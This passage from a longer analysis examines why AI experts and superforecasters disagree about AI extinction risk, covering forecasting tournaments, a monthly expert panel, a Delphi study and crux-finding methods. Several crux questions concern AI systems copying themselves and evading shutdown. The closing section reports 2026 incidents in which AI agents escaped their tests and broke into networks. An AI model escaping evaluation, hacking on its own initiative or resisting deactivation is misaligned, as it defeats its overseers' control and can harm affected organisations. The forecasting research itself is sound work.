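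The disagreement may have other explanations. An expert who had discussed AI risk for years would have heard most of the sceptical arguments before the tournament. Each group may also have thought the other's opinion was poor evidence. Superforecasters could have suspected that AI experts chose their field because they were worried, and experts could have suspected that superforecasters didn't understand the technology. The tournament's results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they make it unlikely that haste caused most of the disagreement.

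A survey after the tournament tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected AGI at different times. Among respondents, the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, and the gap in log-odds fell only from 2.2 to 1.8. The groups were closer on extinction by 2200, with medians of 3% and 7% on the same assumption, a gap of 0.9. However, the later questions covered extinction from any cause, which may also have brought the answers closer together.

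### The spread within each group

Individual forecasts differed far more than the group medians did. The tournament's public data include 163 forecasts of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%. That range spans 13.3 in log-odds, compared with a gap of 2.1 between the median superforecaster and the median AI expert.

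Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros, and their highest nonzero answer was about 100 billion times their lowest. The AI experts' answers were closer together but, apart from two outliers, still ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Knowing someone's group would have been little help in guessing their forecast.

The AI experts' forecasts for 2030 were even more scattered, covering about ten orders of magnitude. Some of this variation may not reflect different beliefs. Two people who are both confident that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 could easily write 0.01% and one in a billion, because people don't learn to tell such small probabilities apart in ordinary life.

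### Percentages and odds

Members of the public gave much lower estimates of extinction from any cause when asked for a "1 in X" chance, as they did for extinction by AI. Yarrow Bouchard recounts the result in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025). The median for extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they saw examples of familiar events and answered in odds. The difference, 13.6 in log-odds, is slightly larger than the range of the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts about AI.

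The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was only slightly less likely than the last of these. Perhaps many people decided extinction was less likely than a particular baby becoming president, and then chose a somewhat larger number for X. If so, less extreme examples would have produced a much higher probability. But percentages can mislead people too, because most of the ones they see in daily life are between 5% and 95%, so 1% may feel like the smallest answer available. Since the format and the examples changed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

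The public's answers of 5% and 1 in 15 million probably both mean something like "unlikely". Neither is a truer measure of what the public believes, and neither supports a calculation that depends on the exact figure. High probabilities are harder to dismiss in this way, because someone who writes 40% almost certainly doesn't mean one in a million.

Nobody yet knows how far this applies to experts. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether the experts' figures would also have fallen if the institute had asked for odds. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for low-probability forecasts among the topics the institute wants to study. If asking for odds lowered both groups' answers by the same factor, the AI experts' estimate would still be eight times the superforecasters', but the gap in percentage points would nearly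 disappear. If superforecasters are more used to writing small numbers, the ratio might shrink as well.

### Which group was right about the short term

Some of the tournament's questions were about the next few years, so that the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether accurate forecasters took one side on the long-run risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the first 38 of 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened in AI.

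| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but the superforecasters were more surprised than the experts. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives evidence of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but this is valid only if the four outcomes were independent. The same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the true figure is probably much closer to what a single outcome would provide, which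 is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts may simply have expected faster progress in technology generally, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

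Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual accuracy was also almost unrelated to people's estimates of the long-run risks. (Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts did tend to be less worried, but that isn't evidence that they are right about extinction.)

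Short-term accuracy was unlikely to resolve much of the disagreement about AI risk, because concerned and sceptical experts had made very similar short-term forecasts. Someone could also predict correctly how quickly AI would learn mathematics but misjudge whether people could control it. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so a simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical participant. A high score may therefore reflect caution more than insight into AI.

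The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### A panel that answers every month

A single tournament can't track how people's views change with the evidence. In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month and will run until 2028. The panel includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

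In the first three waves, the experts disagreed widely, but their professions explained very little of the disagreement. The institute made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of different professional groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. Economists were not clearly more sceptical about AI progress than computer scientists, and people in the industry were not clearly more optimistic. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected less progress where the two groups differed.

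One question was whether by 2040 AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems. The median expert gave this a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave it at least 81%, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

Superforecasters may also have expected slower progress than the AI experts did, which would help explain the gap in the earlier tournament. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the AI experts gave 12%. These figures are close to those of the median expert in the institute's 2026 report, who gave 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. Different expectations about speed can't be the full explanation, though, because assuming an early arrival of AGI closed little of the gap on extinction.

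### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The panel's best-known result needed a correction. Its first survey described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prizewinning novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

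But the experts had forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what happened. Bouchard pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report by early December after discussions with Bouchard and titotal. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The difference matters because a forecast of votes mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it is, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The average vote she expects is then

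0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is her best answer under the institute's rule, which penalizes the square of the error. If the rule penalized the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. If she misread the question, as at least one panellist admits doing, she would write 23%. titotal suspects that many others misread it too, since the description of the scenarios was more than three pages long. That makes it impossible to infer what the experts believed from the published average.

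The format can also hide disagreement. If two people share Maya's view of the panel, but one is certain that progress will be rapid and the other is certain that it won't be, they would answer 90% and 20%. Their answers differ by only 70 points, although their beliefs about progress differ by 100. People with different beliefs can even give the same answer. As titotal notes, a forecast of 50% could come from someone who is unsure about AI and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks panellists choose at random.

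The institute asked for predictions of the panel's votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but it can count the votes and reward whoever predicted them best. Its research director, Ezra Karger, adds that a panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict how everyone else will vote. titotal accepts that questions need to be scorable, but recommends also asking directly for the probability that progress will be rapid. Asking both questions seems better, because most readers want the direct answer. The error affected one of 18 questions, and titotal doesn't think it undermines the rest of the report.

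Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and worried that calling it "slow" would make people expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. People who disagree that much about what AI can do now may give different forecasts even if they expect the same amount of further progress.

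### Three rounds of anonymous ratings

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe one that ran from September to November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

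For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They also rated how vulnerable various groups were to the risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous comments and summaries of those comments.

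Saeri and colleagues wanted the rounds to remove artificial disagreement, which arises when people misunderstand a definition or haven't thought a question through. For instance, a participant who had misread "infrastructure provider" might notice the mistake after reading other people's comments and change a rating. Disagreement that remained after three rounds would more likely be genuine. Anonymity was supposed to keep people from deferring to famous colleagues.

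The published results give the panel's final answers but not how much they changed between rounds, so they don't show how much agreement the method created. Later rounds began with each person's previous answers filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

By the end, participants broadly agreed that AI users and the general public are the most vulnerable. For most risks, they also agreed that developers of general-purpose AI have a high level of responsibility, and they gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high ratings. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and enough matched it exactly (more than 60% according to the methods section, but more than 50% according to the supplement). The panel reached consensus on 81% of ratings with a median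 of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

Part of that contrast follows from the rule. A median of 5, the top of the scale, is possible only if at least half of the participants chose 5, which already meets most of the second condition, but a median of 3 is possible even if only a third chose 3.

Participants agreed less about what to worry about most. When they picked their top three concerns for the next five years, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists. Random picks would have put each risk on 12.5% of lists.

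### Disagreements that survived the rounds

Some of the remaining disagreement was artificial. In comments from the later rounds, one participant asked whether "harm" meant all the damage that follows from using AI, or only the damage beyond what would have happened without it. The participant's example was a medical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get. Two experts could agree on every fact and still give different ratings because they had compared the formula with different alternatives.

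Saeri and colleagues judge that the disagreement about vulnerability is largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They consider the disagreement about responsibility largely normative, meaning that it depends on values. For example, participants disagreed about the responsibility of companies that supply computing power and data. Whether such a company is to blame when someone else's AI system causes harm depends partly on how much blame to assign to distant causes, which more data won't settle.

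The comments support this, but they also include factual claims. One participant compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that responsibility must at some point pass from the maker to the user. Another argued that infrastructure providers are highly responsible because they decide which models and bias checks are available, and at what price. Whether providers have that much influence is an empirical question.

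The definition of responsibility made the disagreement harder to interpret because it combined an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so, and how far it causes the harm. Suppose two people agree that a cloud company could easily prevent some harm but has no duty to. One might rate its responsibility as 4 because it has the ability, and the other as 2 because it lacks the duty. Their dispute would be verbal in Chalmers's sense. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about the three parts separately, so their view that the whole dispute is normative is an untested interpretation.

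On severity, experts disagreed most about the least likely and most extreme outcomes. Their average severity scores clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but they gave very different probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on level 3. Another puts 25 points on level 1, 10 on level 2, 30 on level 3, 10 on level 4 and 25 on level 5 (catastrophe). Both average 3, but the first expert sees no chance of a catastrophe and the second sees a 25% chance. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed more about risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record on which to base estimates, than about some familiar ones such as cybercrime.

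For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if organisations and governments take no new measures. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave only a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but these figures are hard to compare because the two studies defined catastrophe differently. The tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's required more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. An expert could expect cybercrime to cause $100 billion in losses and still think 800 million deaths very unlikely.

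The panel also consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, so it may have been more worried than AI experts in general. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposed these disagreements but didn't resolve them, and they suggest that adversarial collaboration might.

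## Structured exchanges that look for cruxes

Experts in a Delphi study read each other's anonymous comments, while opponents in an adversarial collaboration talk to each other and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. There are two main ways to find these cruxes, one based on conversation and the other on probabilities.

### Double crux, step by step

The conversational method comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning at workshops. Suppose one person thinks middle school students should wear uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. They look for another statement they disagree about, where each would switch sides on uniforms if they were wrong about it. The statement might be that uniforms reduce class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other by their clothes.

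CFAR's procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence is enough, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete. The two people define their terms and choose a test case. "Should you have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday?" is easier to discuss than "Should you be more outgoing?"
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes before comparing lists, or they search together by saying what would make them give up a belief.
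4. Check the result. Both people imagine learning that they were wrong about the crux, and ask themselves whether they would really change their minds.
5. Repeat. The crux often becomes the next disagreement, until they reach something they can look up or test.

CFAR counts finding a double crux as progress even if nobody can settle it yet, because the two people now agree on what their argument depends on. Some arguments end at the second step, when people define their terms and discover that they agree.

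The method needs people who accept that they may be wrong, assume good faith, are curious, and believe that the question has a true answer. It therefore suits forecasts better than disputes about values. It also works badly when a belief rests on many reasons. CFAR mentions people who have eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough. They could lose any one reason without changing their minds, so none is a crux. If two people disagree about what counts as evidence, they may return to that disagreement each time they repeat the process. In *Double Crux*, a later version of the description, Sabien still labels it preliminary and tentative.

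### Cruxes with probabilities

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% and someone who puts it at 1% both think that a catastrophe probably won't happen, so neither has a side to switch to. They can use conditional forecasts instead, which are probabilities that assume some other event does or doesn't happen. Each person estimates how likely the event is, how large the risk would be if it happened, and how large the risk would be if it didn't. Their overall estimate should then be

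risk = P(event) × risk if it happens + P(no event) × risk if it doesn't

Suppose the event is that evaluators find, by 2030, an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being switched off. Anna and Ben give these answers:

| | Anna | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 40% | 10% | |
| Risk if it happens | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 |
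| Overall risk | 20% | 1% | 19 |

To predict how far apart they will be afterwards, we need a single probability for the event. The average of their two answers is 25%, which gives an expected gap of

0.25 × 29.5 + 0.75 × 9.5 = 14.5 points

The event is a good crux because learning whether it happens should remove about a quarter of the disagreement on average. Yet if it does happen, the gap between Anna's and Ben's estimates will grow from 19 points to 29.5. The ratio of Anna's estimate to Ben's, however, would fall from 20 to about six if the event happened, and would stay at 20 if it didn't.

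Anna and Ben also disagree about who will move. Anna expects to stay at 20% on average, because that figure already takes both possibilities into account, but by her probabilities Ben's estimate should rise to an average of 2.5%. Ben expects to stay at 1% and expects Anna to fall to an average of 12.5%. However much each of them would learn from a crux, it can narrow the expected gap in percentage points only if they disagree about how likely it is.

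The value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from a crux. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p)

value of information = H(overall risk) − P(event) × H(risk if it happens) − P(no event) × H(risk if it doesn't)

For Anna, this is 0.722 − 0.4 × 0.934 − 0.6 × 0.469, or about 0.067 bits. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would give her 0.722 bits, the most she could gain, so the crux would resolve about 9% of her uncertainty. For Ben, the crux would give only 0.009 bits, but he is already nearly certain, with just 0.081 bits of uncertainty, so it would resolve about 11% of his. The percentages allow comparisons between people with very different starting estimates.

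A question's value of discrimination measures how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer. It is positive for a convergent crux, which should reduce their disagreement, and negative for a divergent crux, which should increase it.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute applied these measures to a dispute between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited the sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, from its earlier tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them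 to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of them.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might transform this century and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants also argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion became combative.

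The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems ruled over a large and prosperous human population wouldn't count.

| | Sceptical, start | Sceptical, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
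|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, or from 5.8 to 5.3 in log-odds. Even this narrowing overstates how much the participants persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity survives, and one gave no reason. The last cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, which is the only reason that resembles an argument from the debate.

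The narrow definition wasn't the main source of disagreement. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median probability was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

### The best cruxes for 2030

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. All but one of the questions would resolve by 2030. The table lists some of the best cruxes and how much of their own uncertainty the median member of each group expected each one to remove.

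| Event by 2030 (shortened) | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.4% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2.0% | 0% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1.4% | 0.9% |
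| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.5% |

These numbers are small. Anna and Ben's imaginary crux would be worth several times as much to them as any of these questions was to the typical participant. Some participants found better cruxes. If each person could learn the answer to the question most useful to them, the median would be 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. But those figures are probably too high, because picking each person's best result from more than 30 rough forecasts also picks out errors that happen to inflate the result.

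The question about METR, which evaluates AI systems, did the most to bring the groups together. It was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour version. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Yael and Blake:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptical) | Gap in percentage points |
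|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |
| Overall risk | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |

Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the odds to combine the two probabilities of the finding into a single probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 21.7 points, by the same arithmetic as for Anna and Ben. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, found that the crux would remove 5.35% of it, and then reduced the gap in points by that percentage. Either way, one of the best cruxes from two months of work would narrow the gap by only about one point.

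Most of that comes from the case where METR finds nothing. Yael would become less worried, because years would have passed without the abilities she thinks are fairly likely to appear. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance that METR would.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group expected to learn nothing about the risk by finding out whether American economic growth would average 4%, whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems, or whether Democrats and Republicans would come to disagree about AI's importance.

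The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% to explosive growth, meaning that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The sceptics' median was 2%. Learning whether this will happen would remove 8.9% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty, more than any of the cruxes for 2030. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight a lower risk, and four no change. Some reasoned that an AI system productive enough to cause the growth would be dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control such a system. The question was therefore a divergent crux for the typical pair, who expected to disagree more once they knew the answer.

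### Powerful AI and the next thousand years

The two groups agreed closely on how likely powerful AI was to arrive by 2100. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance, and the median sceptic 90%, that AI would by then outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. The groups could still have expected it at different times, for example one in 2035 and the other in 2090.

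The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics argued that people would still be needed for the last few per cent of tasks, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

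The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table shows the median probabilities.

| When a bad outcome first occurs | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
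| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics' figures for the three separate periods add up to nearly 40%, but medians of separate answers needn't add up to the median for the whole period. The groups agreed more closely because the institute asked a different question, with a wider range of outcomes and a much later deadline, and not because anyone changed their mind.

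On existential catastrophe by 2100, the groups finished 5.3 apart in log-odds. Including the milder outcomes reduced the difference to 1.9, and also extending the deadline to 3023 reduced it to 0.4. In percentage points, the wider definition increased the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period cut it to 10. So the groups saw fairly similar total risk, but the concerned group expected the danger within a lifetime, while the sceptics spread it over centuries.

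That difference matters for policy, because someone who expects trouble in 2300 can wait to act. Several sceptics still didn't want to wait. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity exactly as they would to a 25% chance.

### Why the groups moved so little

Many readers of the earlier tournament suspected that the two sides hadn't understood each other. This project makes that less likely, because participants wrote down the best arguments for both sides at the end, and the two groups' lists were very similar. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

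That missing argument is about the burden of proof. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. Sceptics pointed out that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants found it more surprising that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent, since many large animals died out after humans reached their continents.

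The choice of a default outcome can matter more than any single fact. Suppose a sceptic lists five things that must go wrong before humanity dies out, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it. The risk is then 3%. A concerned person might instead list three things that must go right for humanity to survive, each with a 70% chance. That gives a 34% chance of survival, so the risk is 66%. Both can have the arithmetic right, and each can find the other's individual probabilities reasonable.

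Readers of the summary disagreed about which side has the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group relies on long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another accepted that explanation but replied that it doesn't justify the reliance, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader took the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as a very strong sign that its argument isn't good enough. The failure is some evidence of that, but it is weaker evidence because the institute chose these forecasters for their scepticism.

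In Bayesian terms, the two groups started with different priors, the probabilities people hold before considering the evidence. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors can't disagree once each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is a problem when applying the theorem to real disputes. If priors differ, even perfect agreement about the evidence may not narrow the disagreement. Suppose both groups accept evidence that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The sceptic's probability of catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the concerned person's from 25% to 77%. Both have moved equally far in log-odds, but the gap between them in percentage points has tripled.

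Different starting points can't be the whole explanation, though, because the groups also expected to draw different conclusions from the same event. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. Some concerned participants thought the finding would mean time was running out, while others were reassured that evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

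Distrust is another possible reason. The best crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would learn nothing if three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, and one sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups don't trust each other's reasoning.

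But the comparison isn't quite fair. If a researcher's estimate fell from 20% to 10%, it would still be 100 times the median sceptic's, so a sceptic who fully trusted the researcher would have no obvious reason to lower their own. The question about superforecasters described a much more surprising change, from 0.4% to at least 5%. It would be fairer to ask sceptics how they would react if the alignment researchers' estimates fell to 0.01%, or to ask both groups how they would react if the other group came to agree with them.

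Finally, the cruxes may resolve too early to be informative, since they cover the seven years to 2030 and the main question runs to 2100. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. This helps explain why the short-term cruxes were weak. It doesn't explain why two months of argument had so little effect, since an argument can persuade people before 2030. Questions that resolve later might not help either, as the one on explosive growth shows.

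Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars reported a change of belief in about 34% of their answers, reported none in 24%, and said it was complicated in 41%. They rarely abandoned their theories, but they often gained a better idea of when each theory held.

The evidence is consistent with participants having different priors and different ideas of what future events would mean. Their disagreement about the burden of proof is largely a disagreement about priors. Distrust probably contributed, but the project didn't measure it well. It's hard to say how far these findings apply to other experts, because the project had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose for their disagreement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so their caution about long arguments may come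 from their experience as forecasters rather than their views on AI.

### Whether people know their own cruxes

All these calculations assume that people can predict how they would react to an event, and the project gave some reason to doubt this. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of policy developments.

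Answers also depended on how long people thought about them. One question described a scenario in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate disasters before 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, below their usual estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Presumably some people imagined that the world was losing control of AI, while others imagined that the disasters would frighten people into acting.

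Language models make the same problem easier to study, because a model can forecast an event many times from scratch. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the cruxes of a question in advance. They then collected many separate forecasts of the same event, compared them in pairs, and recorded the factual assumptions on which each pair differed. The questions covered 59 basketball games and 15 events from a public forecasting site.

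For example, a model predicted in advance that whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt would depend on whether the company kept enough cash. But an assumption about cash that every forecast shares can't explain why some forecasts give a higher probability than others. The forecasts differed in how much weight they gave to a rival airline's recent bankruptcy. Overall, the cruxes generated in advance matched the real differences less often than a random shuffle of the same cruxes would have. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many.

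The result suggests a useful check for human experts too, though people may know their own reasons better than language models know theirs. Researchers could compare many experts' written arguments to see which assumptions separate high estimates from low ones, rather than rely on what experts call their cruxes. The analysis of podcast guests did this on a smaller scale.

Researchers can also check proposed cruxes by measuring how opinion changes once the answers are known. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to propose cruxes for 293 questions on a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. For each crux, they compared the average price in the 24 hours before and after the answer became known. More capable models proposed more informative cruxes, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline that measured price changes at random times,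 scoring 0.016 bits to the baseline's 0.007, according to Reber and colleagues. Stronger models have appeared since and may already do better. No market can pay out on extinction, so for AI risk researchers would have to ask the same people for their estimates before and after each event.

### Events that already bear on the cruxes

None of the deadlines has passed, but events in 2026 are relevant to several of the 2030 cruxes, most clearly the break-ins by AI agents that escaped from their tests. One crux was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behaviour". The institute's list of such behaviour includes hacking that a system does on its own initiative, so the break-ins seem to qualify. The crux also requires a developer to try to disable or destroy the system itself, and ending a test would not be enough. Before these events,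 the median concerned participant gave the crux a 30% chance and the median sceptic 5%.

The break-ins are relevant to the question about METR, but they don't settle it. An AI system that can enter another company's network may still be unable to copy itself, support itself and resist being switched off. The question's wording is also open to dispute. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that one of the detailed criteria is much harder to meet than the others, because for the most advanced models it would take a team of human engineers. A sceptical participant complained that a system could pass with very weak versions of all three abilities.

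Even a clear result might not bring the groups together, just as Yann LeCun and Samuel Marks drew different conclusions from the break-ins. Rosenberg and colleagues warn of the same problem. When asked to imagine an AI system resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically counts. They could give very different conditional forecasts and still react the same way to a real event, or give similar forecasts and then disagree about what happened.

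The concerned group's best crux is whether the estimates of five researchers, including Paul Christiano, fall by half. His warning after Jacob Coxon's resignation doesn't suggest that his has. If the others don't become more optimistic either, the concerned group will become more worried and the sceptics mostly won't react. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example pair, the concerned participant would go from 30% to 34% and the sceptic would stay at one in a billion.

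AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics, which bears on another of the cruxes. The median sceptic had given such a result a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 10%. Neither group expected to learn much from it. The median concerned participant thought it would remove 0.3% of their uncertainty, and the median sceptic none.

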